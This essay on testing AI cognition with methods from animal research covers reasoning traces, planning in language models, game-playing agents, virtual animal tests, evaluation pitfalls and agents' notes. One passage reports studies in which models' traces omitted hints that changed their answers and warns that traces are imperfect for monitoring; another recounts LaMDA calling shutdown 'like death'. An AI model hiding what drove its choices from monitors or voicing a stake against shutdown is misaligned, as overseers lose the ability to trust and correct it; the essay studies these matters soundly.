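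Models need written reasoning for long tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models without it could chain only a few steps in one turn, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 with it. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates the longest tasks, measured by the time people take, that a model can complete half of the time without written reasoning. If a model writes out its reasoning and solves a problem well beyond that limit, the reasoning probably helped. The limit is a rough guide, because estimates for the same model can differ several-fold between benchmarks.

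But even if a model needs its reasoning trace to choose, the trace may not accurately record how it chose. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut traces short or inserted mistakes into them, then let the model answer. The answer changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The other traces gave reasons for the answer but omitted the hint.

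A tester can check whether an agent's choice depends on a written comparison by editing the comparison. Suppose an agent has to choose the faster of two routes with three stages each. It writes that the first takes 12 + 9 + 17 = 38 minutes and the second 14 + 11 + 8 = 33. Before the agent names its choice, the tester changes 33 to 43 and lets it continue. If it now picks the first route, its choice depended on the written total. If it still picks the second, it may have noticed the error, or it may have settled on the second route before writing anything. The tester should not edit a conclusion such as "so the second route is better", because a model that only copies its own conclusion would also change its answer.

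This experiment requires access to the trace, which companies often withhold. ARC Prize describes the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves for Astra as opaque, so outsiders can see that keeping it helps but cannot read or edit it. OpenAI's 2026 result is therefore fairly good evidence that later moves depend on earlier reasoning, though the harness also condensed the conversation, but it doesn't show that the reasoning accurately describes how the system chooses its moves. In a joint 2025 paper, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations warned that traces are useful but imperfect for monitoring AI systems, and that further training could make them less informative.

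### Finding a plan and changing it

In 2025, Anthropic researchers looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found activity patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A model that picks one word at a time might not compute possible rhymes until it reaches the end of that line.

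The researchers then changed the activity at that point. When they suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", although this broke the rhyme. Both times, the words leading up to the ending also changed so that the line still made sense. The model was therefore using the planned ending to choose the words before it.

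This experiment is strong evidence that the model plans ahead, but somewhat weaker evidence that it deliberates. Two candidate words were active at once, somewhat like the two routes that a rat's hippocampus represents one after the other. But the experiment does not show that the model judged which word would make the better line. "Rabbit" may have been the stronger response, like the winner in the starlings' race.

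Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent to play the puzzle game Sokoban in 2019 without programming any search into it, and it solved more levels when they gave it extra time to compute before its first move. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the agent sometimes walked in circles in difficult positions, which gave it more time to compute. This circling looks very much like a rat's pause at a fork, but with the agent, experimenters have the advantage of being able to give it extra time and observe the effect.

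Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict, from the Sokoban agent's internal activity, which squares it would cross and where it would push each box. The plan formed over several steps of computation. When they changed the activity to represent a longer route instead of a shorter one, the agent often took the longer route.

Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network behind Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, with its usual search switched off, so that the network chose each move in a single pass. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a classifier could predict from the network's internal activity, with 92% accuracy, which move it would make after the opponent's reply. Disturbing the activity on that future move's target square harmed the choice of the first move much more than disturbing most other squares. The network was therefore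 using a later move to choose the present one. However, deliberation also requires comparing different lines of play, not just following one good line.

### Animal experiments in a virtual arena

The Animal-AI Environment rebuilds animal experiments as a video game, so its tests are closer to putting a rat in a maze than block puzzles or chess are. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) takes three principles from animal research. The subject must already have the basic abilities the task depends on, such as moving about and wanting food. Success must require the skill under study. The experimenter must control other cues, such as smells in a maze.

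The first principle is the hardest to apply to AI systems, because an artificial agent may not know that walls block its way or that it can push boxes. Beyret and colleagues therefore provide an arena where agents can learn this before the test. For a competition that used the arena, they kept the tests secret so that nobody could train an agent on them.

The agent is a ball that sees the arena from its own position, and coloured spheres serve as food. The experimenter can add walls, ramps and movable blocks, or turn off the lights. An updated account, *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023), describes 900 test layouts at ten levels, including radial mazes, food that rolls out of sight, and food that the agent has to pull within reach with a tool.

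Researchers compared several agents with 59 children aged 6 to 10, who each played four tasks per level. The children did significantly better overall, but the two best agents from the competition beat them at simple food retrieval and roughly matched them in choosing between rewards. Both the children and the agents struggled with the levels on causal reasoning, on hidden objects and working memory, and on comparing quantities. No animals played the game, so the results compare the agents only with children. They are also a poor guide to the systems of 2026, because the agents were small networks from 2023 or earlier.

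Voudouris and colleagues also recreated the chamber in which rats press levers. The agent has to press a button and then collect the sphere that appears. Dreamer-v3, a learning agent, did this well above chance, and did better when it began training right in front of the button. Another agent, PPO, did not learn to press the button without this gradual start.

During training, Dreamer-v3 learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to practise in simulated futures. When it acts, it follows the policy it learned from this practice, without simulating the options again. An agent can therefore make good choices because of an internal model without comparing options when it chooses.

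The button chamber could also be used for an outcome devaluation test, for example by making spheres of the same colour reduce the agent's score in another arena. But an agent whose weights no longer change would learn nothing from this unless it had some other memory, and an agent that is still training might need many trials. For a language model, the problem is that learning is too easy, because it can learn from one sentence that the spheres now reduce its score.

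### An outcome devaluation test for a text-based agent

In a hypothetical text game, a tester tells the model, "Pulling the cord brings blue tokens and turning the wheel brings red ones. Blue tokens are now worthless. What do you do?" Almost any current model will turn the wheel.

This version is too easy because the answer follows from the sentences in the context window. Unlike a trained rat, the model also has no habit to overcome, because it has never used the cord.

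A better version would have four stages:

1. The tester trains an open model on thousands of rounds of the game, so that what it learns about the cord and the wheel goes into its weights. The cord brings a blue token 90% of the time, and the wheel brings a red one 50% of the time. Both tokens are worth 10 points.
2. In a separate task about a shop, the model learns that blue tokens have lost value. For a comparison group, red tokens lose value instead.
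3. The model returns to the game and chooses once. It receives no token, and the instructions do not mention which action brings which colour.
4. The tester brings the tokens back to check that the model has understood their new values.

The context window can include the news from the shop, but it must not include the link between the cord and the blue tokens, because the test is whether the model supplies that link itself. Rats gradually stop pressing when no food comes, but the tester can avoid this problem with a model by starting hundreds of copies from the same point and recording one choice from each.

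She should also vary how much value the blue tokens lose. If they fall to 6 points, pulling the cord is still worth $0.9\times6=5.4$ points on average, slightly more than the wheel's $0.5\times10=5$. If they fall to 4 points, the cord is worth only 3.6:

| Value of a blue token | Acts from habit | Avoids whatever has lost value | Compares expected outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Cord | Cord | Cord |
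| 6 points | Cord | Wheel | Cord |
| 4 points | Cord | Wheel | Wheel |

The middle row distinguishes a model that compares the options from one that simply avoids any option it gets bad news about, which a standard devaluation test cannot do. The tester should use made-up names for the tokens and actions, since a model may recognise a well-known experiment, as Gemini recognised Blocksworld. She should also run the test with and without a reasoning trace. If the model multiplies in its trace, she can alter one of the products and see whether the choice changes.

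A model that behaves as in the last column may still have compared the options when it read the news, and then followed its updated preference in the game. The same doubt applies to rats in the two-step task. To settle it for the model, the tester would have to find the options' expected values in the model's internal activity at the moment of choice, swap them, and see whether the model chooses the other option.

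## Judging a reported pass or failure

Dogs once did badly on a standard test of object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. An experimenter put a treat in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the treat there, and showed the dog the empty container. The dogs often failed to find the treat. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) explains that the container distracted the dogs, so they kept track of it instead of the treat. Later studies using other measures suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

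A reported pass can also be mistaken. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, was responding to cues that his owner gave unconsciously.

Voudouris and colleagues find both kinds of error in research on AI. Language models struggle with sums such as 100100100 + 999999, partly because a single token can contain several digits. They do much better when researchers reduce this problem, so their scores on the original sums understated their arithmetic ability. Image classifiers can match people at naming objects, but they may fail when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. They rely mostly on textures and patterns, so their scores on ordinary pictures made them look more like human viewers than they were.

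Five questions help a reader catch both kinds of error. It is best to ask them in order, because a score is not evidence about memory if, for example, the system misunderstood the task.

| Question | Sign that something went wrong |
|---|---|
| Which system did the tester test: the weights, one conversation, or an agent with its notes? | The report gives the model's name but not the text it could see when it answered |
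| Did the system grasp the task? | Its errors fit a different rule, or it scores far below chance |
| Could it succeed without the capacity? | Its score stays the same when the tester changes something that should matter, such as the delay |
| Could its training text have taught it the expected behaviour? | It does well on the published test and much worse on a new one with the same logic |
| Could a failure come from the format? | Its score rises when the tester changes the wording or layout but not the demand on memory |

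### Which system produced the score

A claim that "the model remembered the object" could be about the weights, which many conversations share, a single conversation, or an agent that keeps notes. If a model passes after ten practice trials in its context window, the result applies to the model with those trials in context, and the next conversation starts without them. In the Hangman experiments, a model with the same weights passed or failed depending on whether the software kept the reasoning traces.

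One conversation may involve more than one model, since some products switch between a standard model and a reasoning model partway through. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory thread, and that this entity survives when another model takes over the thread. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) favours treating each model's part of the conversation separately, so that one chat could involve several minds. A tester doesn't have to settle this, but she should record any switch. If one model read the sample and another chose the match, a correct choice shows that the software sent the text from the first model to the second.

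### Grasping the task and needing the capacity

Some models that scored badly on the 2-back test were doing the 1-back test instead. People are less likely to make this mistake because they usually get more help. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects, as in "The keys that the man by the doors holds are rusty". The people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

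Before testing memory, a tester should ask the question immediately after the sample, as experimenters do with crows at zero delay. If a model fails this version, its failure on a harder one is not evidence that it forgot anything.

A system that understands the task may still pass without the capacity being tested. For instance, an animal can keep its body pointed at the answer during a delay instead of remembering it. *Working Memory as an Indicator for Comparative Cognition* (2020) recommends checking for brain activity that lasts through the delay and differs between samples. When a monkey or crow chooses wrongly, this activity can match the wrong sample. If an animal passes without this activity, the experimenter should change the procedure so that the animal can't use its behaviour to keep track of the answer.

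This check is less useful for a language model, because a word stays in the context window without any activity in the model. The tester can instead remove each possible source of the answer in turn and see whether the score falls. She should also look for cues like those Hans used, such as the correct option always coming first.

### Imitation of human behaviour

In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who believed that the language model LaMDA could feel, leaked a conversation in which it wrote that being switched off "would be exactly like death for me". In an essay republished by York University's news site (YFile, 2023), the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch explain why such statements are poor evidence of feeling.

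The gaming problem is that a system without feelings can use what people have written to mimic the behaviour that persuades people it has feelings. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a model that learns to continue human writing also learns which descriptions of fear sound sincere. The problem also applies to nonverbal behaviour. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient for training doctors that responds to pressure with a pained facial expression, and to do this it only has to convert pressure into a typical human response.

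Animals give us no such reason for doubt. An octopus that nurses a wound has not learned from human writing what people take as a sign of pain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that we don't suppose an animal learned its pain behaviour by imitating creatures in pain, whereas a language model learned from the writing of people who feel pain.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) puts the point in terms of probability. Humanlike language is strong evidence of a trait only if it would be much less likely without that trait. For a behaviour $B$ and a trait $T$,

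$$\frac{P(T\mid B)}{P(\text{not }T\mid B)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not }T)}\times\frac{P(B\mid T)}{P(B\mid\text{not }T)}$$

Suppose a creature has a 10% chance of being able to feel pain, and is six times as likely to nurse a wound if it can. Seeing it nurse a wound raises the chance to 40%. If a chatbot is only 1.2 times as likely to describe pain when it feels pain, the description raises a 10% chance to about 12%. Andrews and Birch go further and hold that a marker that can be gamed is no evidence at all. Strictly, this is true only if the behaviour is equally likely with or without pain. But nobody knows how to estimate these probabilities for a model trained on human writing, so it is sensible to give its statements very little weight.

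Imitating an ability sometimes requires having it. A model that learns to continue the writing of people who add numbers will get new sums right only if it can add. In a memory test, the tester can also choose the sample at random after training, so the training text can't reveal that the sample is, for example, a green kettle. If the model later chooses the correct sample on many such trials, it must have got the information from somewhere else. Imitation is therefore a weak explanation for the correct choices, though it could well explain why the model says "I remember seeing the kettle". It may also explain the model's strategy, since the model may have read that people repeat a sample to themselves or write it down.

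Another reply is to look at how the system works. In *How Could We Know When a Robot was a Moral Patient?*, Shevlin proposes looking for mechanisms shared with animals. Andrews and Birch also want evidence a system can't game, such as the kinds of computation it performs. For example, they would take signs of pain seriously in a neuron-by-neuron copy of an animal's brain.

Evers's commentary *To understand sentience in AI first understand it in animals* responds to an argument that current theories of consciousness aren't ready to be applied to systems that work differently, because the theories rest on evidence from humans and don't show which human features are essential. The proposed alternative is to compare animals that may have evolved feelings independently, such as octopuses, crabs and mammals, to see what they have in common. Evers finds the case for studying animals compelling but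 thinks the difference between living and non-living things needs more discussion. A feature that all sentient animals share might still not be enough to make a machine sentient.

### Demanding human-like means

Millière and Rathkopf, by contrast, argue that researchers are often too quick to deny abilities to language models. They distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, which is how well it could do under ideal conditions. Researchers often point out that a model may do well without competence, but less often consider that a competent model may do badly.

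The way a tester asks can cause such a failure. To test a model's grammar, she can ask it to pick the better sentence from "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", or compare the probabilities it gives to the two. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that comparing probabilities often gave better results. Picking a sentence requires the model to judge grammar explicitly as well as be sensitive to it.

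A model may also need more computation. One experimental model can repeat its internal calculations before answering. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks into jars and needed larger jars because either the jars or the glow sticks were too big. The model preferred "jars" after only a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

An animal may fail a test because the reward doesn't motivate it. A snake that eats once a month has little reason to work for food on trial after trial, but *Working Memory as an Indicator for Comparative Cognition* suggests that it might work to get from a cold place to a warm one.

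A defender of a model could explain away any failure by blaming the test's format. In one disputed case, language models solved letter-pattern puzzles but did worse when the experimenters shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version required counting through the new alphabet, which language models do badly.

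The tester can check whether trouble with counting explains a model's failure by testing counting separately. If the model can say which letter comes two places after Q in the new alphabet but still fails the puzzles, counting is not a good explanation. The case for dogs was convincing because they succeeded on other tests of object permanence, and a claim that a model has a hidden ability needs similar support.

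Millière and Rathkopf also criticise what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. They argue that a model that looks up memorised sums cannot add, but one with a general method can, even if no person adds that way.

This is fair for abilities such as addition, which we define by what they achieve. It is less convincing for working memory, which we define partly by how the subject holds information. A tester can require a small store that keeps information active without requiring neurons. The mechanism doesn't matter if the claim is only that a system can retain a fact and use it, but it matters a great deal if someone wants to infer consciousness from working memory, as Nieder does for animals.

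### Whether an agent's notes are its own memory

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, compare two people on their way to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it.

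Clark and Chalmers rely on what philosophers call the parity principle, which holds that a part of the world is part of the cognitive process if it does a job we would readily call cognitive in the head. Their example is the video game Tetris, in which players turn a falling shape on the screen to see whether it will fit. This takes about 0.3 seconds, while turning the shape in the mind takes about a second. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to count only the mental turning as thinking.

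They don't count every useful notebook as memory, though. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, apply their conditions to AI agents. The examples in this table show what meeting or failing each condition could involve:

| Otto's notebook | An agent that meets the condition | An agent that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| He always has it and rarely acts without consulting it | Software checks the notes before every action | The agent saves notes but seldom opens them |
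| He can easily find what he needs | The relevant notes appear in the context window | The agent has to guess the right search term |
| He trusts what he reads | The agent acts on the note | The agent ignores the note and works out a new answer |
| He accepted the information in the past (a condition they suggest only tentatively) | The agent wrote the note itself | Someone else added the note |

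Khan and Lipizzi found that the agents in one of their experiments met these conditions only partly. The agents had to recall five facts about a trip after the conversation had outgrown a deliberately small context window. They recalled none without a store and 3.6 to 4.8 on average with one. They saved up to 17 items but consulted the store only once per run, and every fact they missed was in the store but not among the items they had retrieved. Parity with Otto therefore requires an agent to use its notebook as he does, as well as to have one.

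*The Library Theorem* (2026) argues that a language model with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system, not just a model with a tool, provided it consults the files. This fits how people judge an assistant who keeps good records. They care much more about whether she can find last month's decision than whether she remembers it unaided.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can reliably influence thinking without being part of it. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. A tester could similarly change an address in an agent's notes and see whether the agent goes to the wrong place. If it does, the notes guide its actions but aren't necessarily part of its memory. A wrong entry in a public directory would also mislead a visitor, and nobody would call the directory part of her memory.

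Notes may also do a different job from memory. Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, argues that Otto's notebook lacks important functions of biological memory, which reconstructs the past and helps regulate what a person believes. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), an outside store changes the task from recalling something to finding and recognising it. But *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes the view of some supporters of extended minds that a tool can be part of thinking by adding something the brain lacks, so it doesn't need to work like the brain.

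When an agent reliably consults its notes and acts on them, it seems reasonable to say that the whole agent has a long-term memory of what it wrote down. This doesn't mean that the model inside it has one. It also doesn't mean that the agent has working memory in the human sense, since a file keeps its contents whether or not anything is using them. Khan and Lipizzi class Otto's notebook as long-term memory, but argue that a much faster store, which the agent consults at every step, could serve as working memory. They mean a role in the agent's design and do not claim that it works like human working memory.

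Parity also requires comparing an agent that has notes with a person who has a notebook. That person could pass a delayed matching test after a year. Comparing the agent with an unaided person or pigeon would mostly measure the advantage of writing things down. Even if the notes are part of the agent's mind, this is not evidence that the agent is conscious. Clark and Chalmers argue that beliefs can extend beyond the head, but they allow that experiences may depend only on what is inside it.

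### Auditing an invented report

Suppose a company announces that its agent has "a ten-minute working memory, far longer than a pigeon's". In its test, the agent saw a picture of an object, such as a green kettle, and could write in a log. The software then closed the session. Ten minutes later, it opened a new session with the log in the context window, showed the agent the kettle and a red lamp, and asked it to choose the object it had not seen. Each of the 200 trials used new objects, which the software picked at random, and the agent was right on 190, or 95%. The company also published the logs:

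| What the agent had written | Trials | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| A usable description of the sample | 180 | 180 |
| Nothing that identified the sample | 20 | 10 |

The company tested an agent with a log. The model's weights did not change between the sessions, and the log was the only part of the first session included in the second. The score therefore applies to the model, the log and the software together.

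The agent clearly understood which object to choose, since it chose the new one on all 180 trials with a usable log entry. If it had misread the instruction and chosen the familiar object, it would have been wrong on all of these.

**Could it succeed without the capacity?** It could succeed without working memory by reading the log. An agent that always used a good entry correctly, and otherwise guessed between the two objects, would have an expected accuracy of

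$$0.9+\frac{0.1}{2}=95\%$$

which is exactly what the company reported. The ten-minute delay adds nothing, because the file would be the same after a month. The comparison with pigeons is therefore meaningless.

**Could training text have taught it the behaviour?** Training text could not have taught the agent which object would be the sample, but it may have taught the agent to write down anything that looks like part of a memory test. That would matter if the company claimed that the agent takes useful notes unprompted. If the log contained "I remember the kettle vividly", the reader should give that sentence no weight.

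The test's format may have caused the failures. All ten errors came on trials without a usable entry, so the reader should find out why the entries were unusable. If they stop in the middle of a word, a length limit may have cut them off. If they describe "a blue cup" and both options were blue cups, the description was too vague. Neither problem would mean that the agent forgot something it had stored.

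The result shows at most that this agent usually records which object it has seen and, when it can read the record in a later session, uses it to choose the other object. This ability is useful, but the result is no evidence that the model can remember the object without the record.

The next control is to run 200 new trials and delete the log on a random half of them, after the agent has written in it and before the second session. The 20 trials without a usable entry can't replace this control, because there are too few of them and the agent may never have taken in the sample properly. The agent should score about 95% on the 100 trials with the log and about 50% on the 100 without it. If it guessed on the trials without the log, it would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time. If it does that well without the log, the tester should first look for a leak, such as a creation date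 that shows which picture file is ten minutes old.
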